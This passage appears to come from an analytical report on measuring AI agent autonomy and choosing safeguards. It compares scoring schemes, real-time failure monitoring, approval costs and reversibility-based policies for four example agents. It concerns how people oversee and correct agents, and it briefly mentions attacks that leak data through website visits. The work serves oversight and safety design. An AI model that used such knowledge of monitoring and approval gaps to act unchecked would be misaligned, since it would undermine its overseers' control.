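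In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Peter Cihon and colleagues rate agents by reading the code that connects a model to its tools, without running it. They score impact (the agent's possible actions and its environment) and oversight (how its steps are organised, when it consults a person and what people can observe). The observation score is relevant to whether people could notice a failure, but the scheme does not score fallbacks or reversibility.

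Three researchers tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen. Their overall agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.64. It was 0.65 on when the agent consults a person, 0.47 on what people can observe, and 0.30 on the agent's possible actions. In this small sample, authority was easier to read from the code than observability. The researchers have not yet compared the scores with how the applications behave when run.

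Partnership on AI is a non-profit that works with companies and civil society groups. Its *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* addresses the narrower question of how much automated monitoring an agent needs, focusing on agents that act autonomously over several steps. According to the paper, these agents need more monitoring as the stakes rise, as their actions become harder to reverse, and as they gain affordances such as choosing their own tools or remembering earlier sessions.

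Partnership on AI's guidance lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. These are illustrations, not test results. Classifying deleted data as irreversible is a cautious default, since a deleted file may be easy to restore from version control.

Srivastava and Sah score decision authority, difficulty of override and slowness of detection from 0 to 1, and take the highest score as the automation level. An agent that decides for itself scores 1 for authority, so it scores 1 overall however easily people can stop it. The repository agent and the overnight agent would therefore get the same score. Srivastava and Sah do not apply the rule consistently, since they put Knight Capital's fully automatic trading at about 0.9. They describe how to test their index on incident data but have not done so.

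### Safeguards for the four example agents

The table ranks the four agents by authority on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, by difficulty of correction on the illustrative five-level ordering, and by Safin and Balta's pair of levels.

| Agent | Authority (of 10) | Difficulty of correction (of 5) | Autonomy and agency (each of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight agent | 7 or above | 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Repository agent | 7 or 8 | 2 | 5 and 4 |
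| Payments agent | 5 | 4 | 4 and 5, or 1 and 5 if a person starts each payment |
| Suggestion agent | 4 | 1 | 2 and 3 |

A two-axis profile does not rank all four agents, because the repository agent is higher on one axis and the payments agent is higher on the other. A company deciding which of these two to deal with first also needs to estimate how often each one fails and how much damage its failures do.

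The rankings lead to different safeguards for three of the agents.

| Agent | Based on authority | Based on correctability | Based on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight agent | Approval for each command, or someone on watch | Backups that its credentials cannot reach, and an automatic halt | Separate backups, then approval for whatever remains irreversible |
| Repository agent | Approval for each edit | Frequent commits and practice in restoring them | Free editing with automated tests, and approval before a release |
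| Payments agent | Little beyond the existing approval | A cancellation period and prompt checks of completed transfers | Better information for the approver, plus the cancellation period |
| Suggestion agent | Little | Little | Little, as long as the user reads the proposal |

Suppose the repository agent makes 300 edits a day and the payments agent prepares 20 transfers. Reviewers with a full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took about 39 seconds per request. At that rate, approving every edit would take more than three hours, and approving every transfer would take 13 minutes. A company that ranked autonomy only by who decides would spend most of its reviewers' time on edits that developers can reverse.

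Approval works badly for the overnight agent because the staff are asleep. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* gives the general rule that approval for each action is not an available safeguard when the action cannot wait long enough for a competent person to review it. Consent given the evening before is no substitute, since *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that people must be able to withdraw an agent's permissions while it is working. Separate backups would protect the data even if no one was awake to intervene.

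Safeguards can also change as evidence accumulates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends matching human decisions to an action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. A good record on edits would be weak evidence that the repository agent is reliable on releases, which are different and harder to reverse.

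A rule based on reversibility does not necessarily reduce approval requests. Under Waghmare and Sufi's default policy, an agent may make a fully restorable change and then report it. It must ask before taking an action whose effects people can only compensate for, unless it has an approved budget, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own. They applied a version of this policy to recorded benchmark runs. In 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule based on whether an action reads or changes data.

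The policy covered all 29 attacks that the researchers could link to a particular action, while the simple rule covered 18. That advantage came entirely from treating website visits as a possible way to leak data. Saving copies of files beforehand removed only one approval request from the ordinary runs, because hardly any actions were private file changes that a copy could undo.

Tools with a complete undo also seem uncommon. Of the 203 tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry that do more than read, 115 have the draft label irreversible and only 31 are labeled fully restorable. A company that wants to replace approvals with corrections may therefore first have to build the drafts, delays and backups that make correction possible.
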